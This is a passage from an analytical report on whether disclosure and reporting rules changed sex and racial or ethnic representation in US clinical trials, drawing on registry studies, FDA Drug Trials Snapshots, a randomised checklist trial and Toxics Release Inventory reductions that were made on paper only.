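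Even 26 percent overstates how many trials analysed results by sex, because it includes trials that only adjusted for sex. Adjustment corrects for ways men and women may differ, such as in their risk of a heart attack. It still produces one estimate of the drug's effect for everybody, so a doctor cannot learn from it whether the drug works less well in women.

GAO found in 2015 that NIH staff had no required place to record whether a trial planned to compare the sexes, and that the agency could not say what percentage of its trials were designed to do so. NIH agreed to fix this. Staff began recording the information in fiscal year 2016, and the December 2021 report to Congress included figures on researchers' plans. The National Cancer Institute now reports that 75.8 percent of its phase 3 enrolment records in 2024 were subject to the requirement to analyse results by sex, from which single-sex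 trials are exempt. These figures cover requirements and plans, so they don't measure how many analyses were published. The rule requiring some phase 3 researchers to post their analyses on ClinicalTrials.gov came too late to affect the trials in Geller's rounds.

Researchers outside NIH's largest trials seem to consider sex differences even less. *Inclusion of sex and gender in biomedical research*, a survey of study plans at the University of Pennsylvania, found evidence of at least moderate sex or gender differences for 65 percent of the proposed topics. Yet 98 percent of the plans did not mention that sex or gender might affect the outcome. Plans that mentioned sex usually did so to say whether pregnant women could take part.

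### The same pattern in the laboratory

In 2016 NIH extended the idea to basic research, requiring investigators to consider sex as a biological variable, including in animal studies, where many laboratories had used only males. *A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) compared papers from 2019 in 34 journals and nine disciplines with a similar survey from ten years earlier. The share of studies that used both sexes rose significantly across the nine disciplines, but the share that analysed the data by sex did not change in eight of them. Most single-sex studies gave no reason for using only one sex.

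As with the 1993 Act, there is no comparison group, and habits could have changed for other reasons over ten years. But the results fit the way the requirement works fairly well. A laboratory can satisfy a reviewer at the planning stage by including female mice, but it does the analysis years later, after NIH has paid out most of the money.

### Why presence is not enough

Some researchers may also skip the analysis because they expect it to show no difference between groups. They would usually be right, because most trials are too small to detect one.

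The earlier calculation for men and women extends to a subgroup of any size. If the subgroup makes up a share p of a trial with N participants, the estimate of the drug's effect in the subgroup rests on only pN people, and the estimate for everyone else rests on (1 − p)N. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is then:

4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = (4σ²/N) × 1/(p(1 − p))

The variance for the drug's average effect is 4σ²/N, so the last factor, 1/(p(1 − p)), is how many times as large the trial must be to detect a difference as big as that effect.

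| Subgroup's share of the trial | How many times larger the trial must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 40% | 4.2 |
| 20% | 6.3 |
| 10% | 11.1 |
| 5% | 21.1 |

If a trial needs 1,000 people to show that a drug works, and 10 percent of them belong to some group, researchers would need about 11,100 people to find out whether that group responds differently, even when the difference is as big as the drug's average effect. For a difference half that size they would need about 44,000, and few sponsors will pay for a trial that large.

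Raising women from 40 to 50 percent of a heart or kidney trial hardly helps researchers detect a sex difference, since the multiplier in the table only drops from 4.2 to 4. The main problem with those trials is that they are too small. The mix matters much more for a small minority group. If a group makes up 10 percent of patients, a sponsor who recruits half of the participants from it needs 4,000 people, instead of 11,100 with proportional recruitment. That trial would be very unrepresentative, with a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 5, but it would be much better at showing whether the group needs a different dose.

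A cheaper way to get enough participants from the group is to combine trials. Eleven similar trials of 1,000 people, each with 10 percent from the group, can together detect about what one trial of 11,000 can, even if each is inconclusive alone. But this works only if the researchers publish their results by group. If they do so at the rate Geller found for sex, a reviewer will find those results for about three of the eleven trials.

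## Did racial and ethnic representation improve as reporting did?

Researchers reported race far more often at the end of the 2010s than at the start, but the mix of people in their trials changed much less. Race is a better test than sex of whether disclosure changes enrolment, because reporting of sex had almost no room to improve. Turner, Steinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Race/ethnicity reporting and representation in US clinical trials*, found that 98 percent of US trials registered since 2007 gave their participants' sex, while only 45 percent gave any information on race or ethnicity. If describing a dataset changes what is in it, minority enrolment should have risen as researchers reported race more often.

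(US agencies treat Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, separate from race, so one person can be both White and Hispanic.)

### Twenty thousand US trials

Turner and colleagues examined all 20,692 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between March 2000 and March 2020 that ran only in the United States and had posted results. These trials had about 4.76 million participants. The share of trials reporting some data on race or ethnicity rose from 26 percent of those registered in 2008 to 91 percent of those registered in 2018.

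The law very likely contributed to this, since the Final Rule took effect in January 2017. But many reports were incomplete. A trial that gave only its number of White participants counts towards the 91 percent. The share of trials with figures for all five main groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian) rose from 11 to 41 percent.

The 2018 figures also come from only 213 trials, compared with 2,334 for 2008. A trial registered in 2018 was included only if it had recruited, finished and posted its results by March 2020, so these trials were unusually quick, and slower ones may report differently. This can't explain the whole rise, though. After adjusting for funder, size, phase and other features, Turner and colleagues found that the odds of reporting rose by 39 percent with each later year.

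Composition changed much more slowly than reporting. In the median trial, the combined share of Black, Hispanic, Asian, American Indian and other minority participants grew by 1.7 percent a year, while the share of trials reporting any race data grew by 13.5 percent a year over the same period. The 1.7 percent is relative to the previous year's share, so a minority share that started at 20 percent would reach about 23.7 percent after ten years. It would take about 19 years to reach 27.6 percent, the minority share in the 2010 census.

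The shortfall varied by group. Among trials that reported all five groups, the median Black share was 10.0 percent, which Turner and colleagues could not distinguish statistically from the census figure of 12.6 percent. The median Hispanic share was only 6.0 percent, against 16.3 percent in the census. No Black participants were enrolled in 21 percent of these trials, but some of those zeros are due to chance because many trials are very small. A random sample of ten people from the US population would include no Black participants about 26 percent of the time.

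*Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* (Buffenstein, Kaneakua and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result with a narrower sample of 2,977 randomised phase 2 and phase 3 adult trials that began between 2008 and 2019. No racial group's share changed significantly, but the Hispanic share rose from about 9 percent in trials that began in 2008 to 19 percent in those that began in 2016, then fell to about 14 percent in the next two years. Reporting seems to have improved, although Buffenstein and colleagues conclude that it did not. By the yearly counts in their tables, at most 31 percent of the trials that began in 2008 reported race, compared with roughly 85 percent of those that began in 2016.

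Trials in children followed the same course. Gotkine's *Race, ethnicity reporting in pediatric clinical trials has improved, finds study* describes work by Brewster and colleagues on 1,183 US trials with 405,376 participants. Between 2007 and 2018, reporting of race and ethnicity rose from 27 to 87 percent. The median shares of participants were 66.4 percent White, 12.0 percent Black, 7.1 percent Hispanic and 0.6 percent Asian, while about a quarter of American children are Hispanic. Asian and Hispanic children were also the most consistently underrepresented relative to disease prevalence and hospital stays. These medians cover the whole period, so they show a large gap but not whether it was closing.

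### Breast cancer, counted against patients

*Examining the Representation of Minority Race and Ethnicity Groups in Breast Cancer* (Dimaano, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) covers a single disease, so it can compare trial participants with patients instead of the census. It includes 1,068 US breast cancer trials published from 2012 to 2022, with 871,683 participants, and compares each trial with people newly diagnosed with breast cancer, of whom 10.5 percent are Black, 7.1 percent Hispanic and 3.5 percent Asian. It uses new diagnoses because a count of everyone living with the disease would include many women in remission, who would not join a treatment trial.

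The share of trials reporting race rose from 68.8 percent in 2012–2016 to 79.3 percent in 2017–2022, and reached 92 percent in 2022. The overall shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian participants were about the same in 2022 as in 2012. Across all years, Black people made up 5.9 percent of participants whose race was reported, a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.56. The ratio was about 0.65 for Asian and 0.43 for Hispanic participants.

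Only 45 of the 785 trials that reported race (5.7 percent) had a ratio above 0.8 for all three groups. In a trial of 30 people recruited at random from new patients, chance alone would leave at least one group below 0.8 about three times in four, so even representative recruitment would not bring the share to 100 percent. But 5.7 percent is still far below the roughly 25 percent expected in trials that small, and the expected share should be higher for larger trials.

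One measure improved. The share of trials with at least one White, one Black, one Hispanic and one Asian participant rose from 19.8 to 30.0 percent between the two periods. This is some progress, although a trial needs only one participant from each group to count. Meanwhile, the share of race-reporting trials that used race in analysing their outcomes fell from 11.6 to 5.5 percent.

Better labeling can also make recruitment appear to have improved. Dimaano and colleagues noticed that many participants appeared only as "non-White" between 2017 and 2019, and that this label almost disappeared in 2021 as the recorded shares of Black and Hispanic participants rose sharply. They think researchers had mostly begun to describe similar participants more precisely.

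### The trials behind approved drugs

Trials that lead to a drug's approval matter most to patients. The FDA's Drug Trials Snapshots come close to an experiment in disclosure for these trials, because in 2015 the agency began publishing who took part but did not tell companies whom to enrol.

Green, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Despite the FDA's five-year plan, Black patients remain inadequately represented*, used the Snapshots to test whether the FDA's action plan, which they date from 2015, had helped. They sorted trials by whether they started before, during or after the plan. In each group, the median trial had one-third of the Black participants needed for adequate representation. Fewer than 20 percent of drugs had data on benefits or side effects in Black patients, and this did not improve. However, the "after" group is probably weak evidence. If the plan ran its full five years,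 only a few very fast trials could have started after it and led to an approval by the time the paper came out in March 2022.

In *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, Zaaijer and Groen (2025) tested whether each racial or ethnic group's share of participants was significantly below its share of the census in pivotal trials for drugs approved from 2017 to 2023. Only 20 of the 341 trials (6 percent) had no significant shortfall in any of the four largest groups (White, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Among trials for drugs approved in 2023, 23 percent had no significant shortfall of Black participants, 30 percent had none of Hispanic participants and 81 percent had none of Asian participants.

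Over the seven years, the share of trials with enough Asian participants rose and the share with enough White participants stayed level. The share with enough Black participants fell after peaking in 2019, and the share with enough Hispanic participants has gradually fallen since 2017. These declines occurred even though reporting was nearly complete throughout. The FDA gave figures for White participants in every trial, for Black participants in 96 percent of trials and for Hispanic participants in 90 percent.

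The study has some weaknesses:

- Seven yearly points make a short series, and the downward line for Hispanic participants is not statistically significant by itself, although a separate test of the same years did find a significant change.
- A significance test is lenient with small trials and strict with large ones. One Black participant out of 30 would pass, at 3 percent, while 360 out of 3,000 would fail, at 12 percent. The FDA published no individual trial sizes before 2022, so the test probably could not take proper account of size for most of these drugs.
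- The comparison is with the census and not with patients.
- Trials take from two to eight years, so some of the drugs approved in 2017 had trials that began as early as 2009, long before the Snapshots existed.

*Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) covers 329 pivotal trials, with 164,726 participants, for cancer drugs approved between January 2018 and November 2024. It compares each group's share of participants with its share of new US cases of the same cancer, rather than with its share of the census population. The pooled ratio of participant share to case share was 0.26 for Black patients, 0.50 for Hispanic patients, 0.97 for White patients and 1.50 for Asian patients.

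Cheng and colleagues found no significant improvement for Black or Hispanic patients over the period, but representation may still have improved. Their best estimate for Black patients was a rise of about 5 percent a year in the ratio, though results varied too much between trials to rule out chance. If that estimate is right, the ratio would go from 0.26 to about 0.35 in six years, which is still very low.

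### Why location matters so much

Much of the gap comes from where companies run their trials. In the 2025 study by Zaaijer and Groen, trials held entirely in the United States were on average 17.7 percent Black, above the census share, and 2.3 percent Asian. The more of a trial's participants lived abroad, the fewer were Black and the more were Asian. The US share of participants in the median trial rose from 33 percent for drugs approved in 2017 to 47 percent in 2020, and then fell to 25 percent in 2023. (The FDA did not give these figures for 2021 and 2022.)

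Such a shift can change composition without any hospital recruiting differently. Suppose 16 percent of participants at US sites are Black and 2 percent of those elsewhere are. With 47 percent of participants in the United States, the whole trial is 8.6 percent Black:

0.47 × 16% + 0.53 × 2% ≈ 8.6%

With 25 percent of participants in the United States, enrollment is 5.5 percent Black. The Black share fell by more than a third, although every site recruited as before.

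Companies have good commercial reasons to run trials abroad. Drug regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan and elsewhere follow common standards under the International Council for Harmonisation, so one global phase 3 trial can support applications in many countries. China joined in 2017 and had doubled its share of the world's trial activity by 2023. Zaaijer and Groen link this growth to the rise in Asian participants, and the falling US share to the decline in Black participants. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations across trials. The disease being studied also matters. In trials of drugs for infections, 18 percent of participants were Black even though only 35 percent of participants were in the United States, probably because many of these infections are common in Africa and Latin America.

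Foreign recruitment does not fully explain the underrepresentation of Black patients in cancer trials either. Cheng and colleagues compared Black patients only with White patients, which removes the effect of recruiting heavily in Asia. The ratio for Black patients rose to 0.37, where 1 would mean proportional representation. Sites in Europe, where most patients are White, could account for some of the remaining gap.

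The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025* (2026) covers 46 new drugs, whose pivotal trials had about 26,000 participants. Only 20 percent of participants in the cancer trials were in the United States, as were 20 percent in the trials for heart, blood, kidney and endocrine diseases. Of the 45 drugs with data on race, 35 had trials in which at most 5 percent of participants were Black. Eight had trials in which at least 14 percent were Black, which is about the Black share of the US population in the census. Five of those eight were among the ten drugs with mostly American participants.

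| Drug | Condition | Participants | In the US | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datroway | Breast cancer | 732 | 8% | 2% | 41% | 11% |
| Lerochol | High cholesterol | 2,322 | 22% | 16% | 4% | 6% |
| Nuzolvence | Gonorrhoea | 744 | 19% | 55% | 31% | 4% |
| Journavx | Acute pain | 2,447 | 100% | 24% | 2% | 35% |
| Nereus | Motion sickness | 681 | 100% | 5% | 9% | 12% |

The last two rows show that holding a trial in the United States helps representation but does not guarantee it. The FDA recommends comparing each group's share of trial participants with its share of Americans who have the disease. Its report does not give the patient shares needed to judge whether 2 percent is low for Datroway.

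### Why the FDA's five-year figures looked better

The FDA's own analysis of the Snapshots from 2015 to 2019 gave a much more favorable picture of Black participation. According to CenterWatch's *FDA*, a trade-press report on that analysis, 16.3 percent of participants were Black, compared with 13.4 percent of the US population, and the share was at or above the census level in every year. Hispanic participants made up 15.3 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in the census, and Asian participants made up 2 to 3 percent, compared with 5.9 percent.

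The main difference is that the FDA counted only the 102,596 participants at US sites, about a third of the nearly 293,000 total. Turner and colleagues cite a study of heart and metabolic drugs in which Black people were less than 2 percent of participants in European and multiregional trials. If 2 percent of the participants outside the US were Black, the share among all participants would be about 7 percent, roughly half the census level. Pfizer also counted only US participants, 103,103 people, in its own trials from 2011 to 2020. It reported that the share of Black participants was above the census level in 56.1 percent of the trials.

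Counting only US sites is a fair way to measure whether American hospitals recruit Black patients, and on average they seem to. But the FDA evaluates a drug using all the evidence, including data from abroad, so how much doctors know about its effects in Black Americans depends on the composition of the whole trial. Comparing enrollment with the census also makes representation look better than it is for diseases that are more common among Black Americans.

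Most of the disagreement between studies comes from these choices:

| Study | Participants counted | Compared with | Ratio for Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA analysis, 2015–2019 | US sites only, approved drugs | Census | 1.22 |
| Buffenstein and colleagues | Trials held only in the US | Census | Above 1 |
| Turner and colleagues | Trials held only in the US | Census | 0.79 (median trial) |
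| Dimaano and colleagues | US breast cancer trials | New patients | 0.56 |
| Green and colleagues | Pivotal trials | Enrolment required | About 0.33 (median trial) |
| Cheng and colleagues | Pivotal cancer trials, worldwide | New US patients | 0.26 |

Ratios above 1 come only from studies that exclude foreign sites and use the census as the benchmark. Cancer trials may also be unrepresentative of trials in other fields. Zaaijer and Groen found that Black people made up an average of 4 percent of participants across 100 cancer trials but 38 percent across seven psychiatric trials.

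### Trials that do enrol minority groups

The best contrary evidence comes from trials in children. Lee, Narang and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity*, identified 363 paediatric trials whose NIH grants ended between 2017 and 2019. The 208 with published results had 99,652 participants, of whom 18.5 percent were Black, against 13.7 percent of US children; 30.0 percent were Hispanic, against 25.6 percent; and 9.2 percent were Asian, against 5.4 percent. White children were under-represented, at 43.0 percent against 49.6 percent. The results barely changed when Lee and colleagues left out trials that aimed to recruit particular groups.

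This shows that researchers bound by NIH's inclusion rule can recruit a diverse group of children, which the pivotal trials do not do. Lee and colleagues think it also shows that NIH's policies work, but there is no matching set of older trials to show whether the policies made any difference. The trials were also mostly of a kind that may be easier to fill with a diverse group. 74 percent tested behavioural programmes, often for mental health, obesity or substance use, and only 14 percent tested drugs. A school-based programme can enrol whoever attends the school. Conditions such as obesity do not affect all groups equally, so some over-representation against the census might reflect who has the condition. Another 155 trials had published no results.

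The same study also found that journal articles sorted race in 43 different ways, and only three articles used the categories that NIH requires. On ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers fill in a structured table, 79 percent of the reports with race data used those categories. A standard form seems to make the description much more usable, whether or not it changes the data.

Government-funded trials also tend to enrol a larger share of Black participants than industry trials do. After adjustment, Turner and colleagues found that the Black share was 26 percent lower in industry trials than in government ones (for example, 7.4 percent instead of 10 percent). All of their trials ran only in the United States, so foreign sites cannot explain that gap. In the cancer trials studied by Cheng and colleagues, industry sponsorship was associated with roughly half the representation of Black patients.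 Unger and colleagues, cited by Dimaano and colleagues, found that 9.0 percent of patients in government-sponsored cancer trials were Black, compared with 2.9 percent in industry ones.

This is what one would expect if the 1993 Act's inclusion rule worked. It is better evidence than any on sex, where government trials had no advantage. But Turner and colleagues did not adjust for disease, and government agencies fund different diseases from companies. The pattern is also inconsistent. Industry trials appeared to enrol more Hispanic participants than government trials, though the difference could be due to chance. In breast cancer, 44.9 percent of government-funded trials had a ratio above 0.8 for Black participants, compared with 44.4 percent of other trials.

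The minority share of NIH research participants barely changed over time either. *Inclusion of people of color in psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Michaels, Purdon and colleagues, 2018) reports that minority groups made up 36.7 percent of participants in 1995 and 37.2 percent in 2016. The number of minority participants grew from about 1 million to almost 15 million, but that growth came from counting far more people overall, so the headcount alone would overstate the improvement in representation.

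NIH warns in its inclusion report for 2009 and 2010 that the two percentages are hard to compare. Until 2002, researchers could record Hispanic participants simply as White on NIH's forms, and those participants did not count as minorities. Under the newer forms, all Hispanic participants and people of more than one race count as minorities. That change should have raised the later percentage, so the apparent lack of change may hide a small decline. NIH's totals can also include research abroad, so they can change when NIH funds a large study in another country. According to NIH, 2.8 million of its 11 million participants in fiscal year 2025 were at sites outside the United States.

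NIH also says that its enrolment should not be compared directly with the census, because the right mix depends on the scientific question and on who has the disease. By that standard, the 37 percent figure alone is not enough to judge whether representation is good or bad.

### How missing early data distort the trend

Researchers using the registry or journals can measure composition only in trials that report it, and in 2008 about three-quarters of trials did not. If those trials differed from the rest, the measured trend will be wrong even if every published number is right.

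Suppose there are 100 trials in each year. Twenty have government funding and are 30 percent minority. The other 80 are 20 percent minority. Nothing about recruitment ever changes, so the true average is always 22 percent. Reporting, however, rises from 26 trials to 91, as in the figures from Turner and colleagues, and government-funded trials start reporting sooner:

| | Trials | Minority share | Reporting in the early year | Reporting in the late year |
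|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-funded | 20 | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 80 | 20% | 16 | 71 |
| Average among trials that report | | | 23.8% | 22.2% |

Diversity seems to fall by 1.6 points because less diverse trials have begun to report. If recruitment had improved by 1.6 points over the same period, the published figures would show no change.

The registry probably has some bias of this kind. Among the trials that Turner and colleagues studied from late 2007 on, 25 percent of those that reported race had government funding, compared with 16 percent of those that did not, and government-funded trials enrolled more Black participants. Phase 1 trials were also more likely to report race and tended to have more Black and Hispanic participants. These patterns would make the early figures look too diverse, so the true rise may well be faster than 1.7 percent a year. The net effect is unknown,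 though, because trials with several sites reported race more often but enrolled fewer Black participants, which would have the opposite effect.

The uncertainty is very large without assumptions about the trials that did not report. Suppose the reporting trials average 25 percent minority participants in both years. When 26 percent of trials report, the average for all trials could be anywhere from 6.5 percent (if the others enrolled no minority participants) to 80.5 percent (if they enrolled only minority participants). When 91 percent report, the range shrinks to between 22.75 and 31.75 percent. The extremes are implausible, but the early data alone cannot rule out a large gain or a large loss.

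The same doubt applies to the rise in Hispanic participation in cancer drug trials, from 4.7 percent in 2018 to 13.1 percent in 2023. Only 52 percent of the trials Cheng and colleagues collected reported ethnicity, and the mix of trials that reported it may have changed from year to year.

The Snapshots best avoid this problem because they do not depend on what researchers choose to publish. Zaaijer and Groen dropped only 12 of 353 trials for lack of demographic data, so the decline they found in Black representation after 2019 is very unlikely to come from changes in who reports. However, the Snapshots cover only approved drugs, and companies seldom release the demographics of failed trials.

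## How can a sponsor comply without changing the data?

The trials behind approved drugs show that a sponsor can fully obey a reporting rule and still recruit as before. Sponsors can also write a report that makes the data look better than they are, or make the report hard to find, and most ways of doing this are legal. Honest sponsors do many of the same things by accident, so an odd-looking table is weak evidence of intent to mislead.

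### Categories that hide a gap

The simplest method is to report minority groups as a single total. In the pivotal trial of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, about 18 percent of participants belonged to racial or ethnic minorities. Kim, Kester and Blumenthal (2022), in *Clinical Trial Diversity in Oncology*, call that figure somewhat misleading because 15 percent of participants were Asian and only 1.6 percent were Black. The drug targets a mutation that is less common in Asian patients than in White or Black patients, so most of the minority participants came from a group less likely to need it.

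A sponsor can also report participants' race as "unknown". *Race reporting and diversity in US food and drug administration (FDA) registration* (Lythgoe, Krell and colleagues, 2021) examined the trials behind 17 approvals of prostate cancer drugs. Of 18,455 participants, 10.5 percent had no recorded race. Most of these were the 1,199 men in a single trial, run in 34 countries, that reported no one's race. Hospitals in some of those countries may not record race.

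Missing race data do not explain the shortage of Black men in these trials. Black men were 2.9 percent of participants, and would have been 13.4 percent even if every man of unknown race had been Black. Among US prostate cancer patients, 16.4 percent are Black, according to the registry figures in Friedson, Humphreys and Cha (2026), *Measuring representation in clinical trials*.

Researchers sometimes change the categories between collecting the data and publishing them. *Underrecording and underreporting of participant ethnicity in clinical trials is persistent* (2023) covers 407 British trials, of which 274 recorded ethnicity. Only 38 reports showed both the recorded and the reported categories, and the two matched in only 13. Researchers can have a good reason to merge categories, since a category with two people in it might identify them.

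### A convenient comparison

A sponsor who can choose the population its trial is compared with can often determine whether the trial counts as representative. FDORA lets companies base their enrolment goals on how common the disease is in each group, but only if that is known. *Prevalence and proportion by age and sex of chronic health conditions* notes that such data are often not readily available. The obvious substitute is the census, which sets a minority group's goal too low for diabetes and other conditions that are more common in that group. *Representation of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander Individuals in Clinical Trials* uses population figures because it lacks current patient figures for most conditions.

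Regulators can also make the mistake of basing a target on the general population instead of on patients. When the FDA approved idecabtagene vicleucel, a cell therapy for multiple myeloma, in 2021, Celgene agreed to report further data on Black patients. The FDA wrote in its approval letter that about 15 percent of US participants should be Black, to reflect the Black share of the country's population. But 21.3 percent of US myeloma patients are Black. If Celgene hit the target exactly, its participation-to-prevalence ratio would be 0.15 ÷ 0.213 = 0.70, below the usual minimum of 0.8.

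Friedson and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters in US cancer trials that began between 2017 and 2023. They asked whether each trial's participants could plausibly be a random draw from American patients with the same cancer, then moved the reference share by 5 percentage points. The answer changed for sex in 24 percent of trials, for race in 32 percent and for ethnicity in 40 percent. A sponsor may have a sound reason for such a shift. For example, the share of Black women is 4.4 percentage points higher among patients with triple-negative breast cancer than among breast cancer patients in general, so a trial of that subtype should have its own benchmark.

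A sponsor can also meet a group's total by recruiting abroad. In the trials of Nuzolvence for gonorrhoea, for example, 55 percent of participants were Black, but only 19 percent of all participants enrolled at US sites, so most of the Black participants must have enrolled outside the United States. A doctor who sees only the total learns little about how many Black Americans took the drug.

Celgene's target avoids this problem by counting only US participants, but a trial that enrolls few Americans can meet it with a handful of people. If 40 of a trial's 400 participants are American, six people are enough to meet a 15 percent target.

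### Plans, exceptions and late reports

In April 2022, before FDORA, the FDA asked companies to submit voluntary plans for enrolling racial and ethnic minorities. *Voluntary Submission of Diversity Plans to Oncology Review Divisions*, by Fashoyin-Aje, Boehmer and colleagues, reports that the FDA's cancer divisions received 76 plans from 42 sponsors over the next year and commented on 31. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Plans* reported that the FDA found few of them acceptable and commented most often on the enrolment goals. Fashoyin-Aje, an FDA official, said in Pink Sheet that specific goals and metrics were missing most of the time. A sponsor that submits a plan without them has no specific target that its enrolment could fall short of.

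The FDA's analysis covered the plans' contents, not who later enrolled. Companies file the plans confidentially, so outsiders cannot say how often sponsors missed the goals they set. Cheng and colleagues point out that filing a plan does not guarantee meeting its targets. However, the lack of progress in their data is a poor test of the plans, because many of the trials probably started before anyone asked for a plan.

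Rules also contain reasonable exceptions that a sponsor can use to avoid work. The FDA can release a company from a required study in children if it decides that the study is no longer feasible or useful, as *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* explains. Companies may also delay posting results for a product that is not yet on the market. *Underrepresentation of Hispanics in clinical trials for liver cancer* found that 573 of 818 registered trials had posted no results. Many of them probably did not have to, since some were old, early-phase or unfinished, and the registry entries do not show which sponsors were late.

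Sponsors may also publish late, or where few people look. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* followed studies that companies had agreed to run on drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. Nearly all the new clinical trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but the vast majority of companies posted them after the FDA's deadline, and about half the trials had not appeared in a journal. Most doctors read the journal article and not the trial report, and in the prostate cancer trials, eight articles did not mention race, although the reports for seven of them did.

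### Telling gaming from failure

Some sponsors try to recruit a representative group and fail. Kim and colleagues describe how eligibility rules can cause this. Type 2 diabetes is more common in Black and Native American people and can damage the kidneys, so a trial that excludes patients with poor kidney function will exclude a larger share of these groups. Kim and colleagues all worked for the drug company Merck, which has an interest in such explanations, but independent researchers describe similar barriers. Dimaano and colleagues list transport, work and childcare, language, the lack of a trial nearby, and researchers who assume a patient will not qualify or be interested. They also mention distrust that goes back to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

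The published table of participants cannot separate these barriers from indifference. Suppose that 12 percent of patients with a disease are Black, and two sponsors each look for participants among 1,000 patients:

| | Sponsor A: Black patients | Sponsor A: others | Sponsor B: Black patients | Sponsor B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at the chosen hospitals | 120 | 880 | 70 | 930 |
| Meet the entry criteria | 60 | 660 | 56 | 744 |
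| Agree to join | 30 | 396 | 28 | 372 |
| Black share of participants | 7% | | 7% | |

Sponsor A chose hospitals whose patients resembled the population with the disease, but its entry criteria excluded some Black patients and others declined to join, whereas Sponsor B chose hospitals with few Black patients to begin with. Screening logs, in which hospitals record whom they considered for a trial and why people were not enrolled, would distinguish the two cases. They would also show how A could have enrolled more Black patients. If A's criteria had excluded Black patients only as often as others, 90 would have qualified and 45 would have joined, about 10 percent of the total. The logs would not show why B chose its hospitals, so an investigator would also need B's records on site selection.

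A sponsor also has a weaker claim that barriers caused a recruitment shortfall if it saw the yearly counts fall behind and changed nothing. *How should trial teams make decisions about the proportions and diversity* gives two examples of what a sponsor can do. Moderna slowed the recruitment of White volunteers during its COVID-19 vaccine trial so that Black and Hispanic volunteers could fill more of the places. A British HIV study called ILANA set targets for women, ethnic minorities and people over 50, and capped recruitment of other groups to reach them.

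### A randomised test of a compulsory checklist

The best evidence on what a compulsory form achieves by itself comes from animal research. The ARRIVE guidelines of 2010 list what a paper on an animal experiment should report, such as how researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. Many journals endorsed them, but reporting did not improve much. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), known as IICARus, therefore tested a firmer approach at *PLOS ONE*. This large journal had only encouraged authors to follow the guidelines.

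Researchers randomised 1,689 manuscripts submitted to a journal between March and June 2015. For 845 of them, the journal told authors that review could not proceed until they completed an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where the manuscript dealt with each item. It handled the other 844 as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the study. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored each of these on 38 items without knowing which group it came from.

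None of the 672 papers complied in full. The median paper met 39.5 percent of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8 percent in the other group. The only item that improved significantly was the description of the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which rose from 52 to 74 percent of papers. Authors can add such details in a few minutes, whereas admitting that nobody calculated a sample size might make a paper look worse. Only 0.9 percent of papers in the checklist group and 1.5 percent of the others reported on all four core safeguards: randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals.

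Full compliance is a very strict standard, and there were signs of smaller gains. For example, 42 percent of papers in the checklist group said whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29 percent of the others. But the journal never compared the checklists with the manuscripts, and it sent papers to review even when their authors had ignored two requests for a checklist. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 had no checklist. The trial also measured only what authors wrote, not how they ran their experiments, so it tested whether a rule changes what people write, which should be the easiest change to achieve.

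A completed checklist can also be wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found three papers from 2018 that came with one, and some of the answers did not match the papers. However, both studies acknowledge that a mandatory checklist at ten Nature journals improved reporting compared with other journals. The Nature journals asked for the checklist at the first revision, when authors had to rewrite the paper anyway. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a checklist can work when a journal handles it differently.

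### Pollution that fell on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory shows how reported pollution can fall faster than actual pollution. Manufacturers must report each year how many pounds of listed chemicals each plant releases, and the reported total fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, think that disclosure pushed some companies to pollute less, but they also explain how a plant could report less without changing anything. It might call a process "on-site recycling" one year, which it had to report, and "in-process recovery" the next, which it did not. The instructions never defined in-process recovery. Companies could also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and choose the method.

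Natan and Miller surveyed plants by telephone for *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998). According to Graham and Miller, they found that half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 came from changes on paper. (Miller worked on both studies.) Such changes are not always meant to mislead, and they can also raise the figures. When paper mills adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some of their reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

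Another part of the fall came from plants that no longer had to report. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, studied Massachusetts, where a plant generally reports a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds and releases the same fraction, its real releases fall by about 96 pounds, but its reported releases fall by 2,000. Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might come from plants dropping below the threshold. An earlier version of her study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), describes 40 percent as the worst case.

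The two estimates cover different places and quantities, so they cannot be added together. Neither measures cheating, since a plant that uses less of a chemical may well have wanted to use less. Both estimates required a second source to compare with the public figures. Natan and Miller telephoned the plants, and Bennear used a state law that also made companies report how much of each chemical they used. Screening logs could provide a second source for trials.

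### Rules that invite paper compliance

Free-text fields let the maker choose the terms. Rencsok and colleagues, cited by Lythgoe and colleagues, found 29 race or ethnicity categories in 72 prostate cancer trials. An undefined term in a standard form can do as much damage, as "in-process recovery" did. California's AB 2013 leaves AI developers similar freedom over the terms they use.

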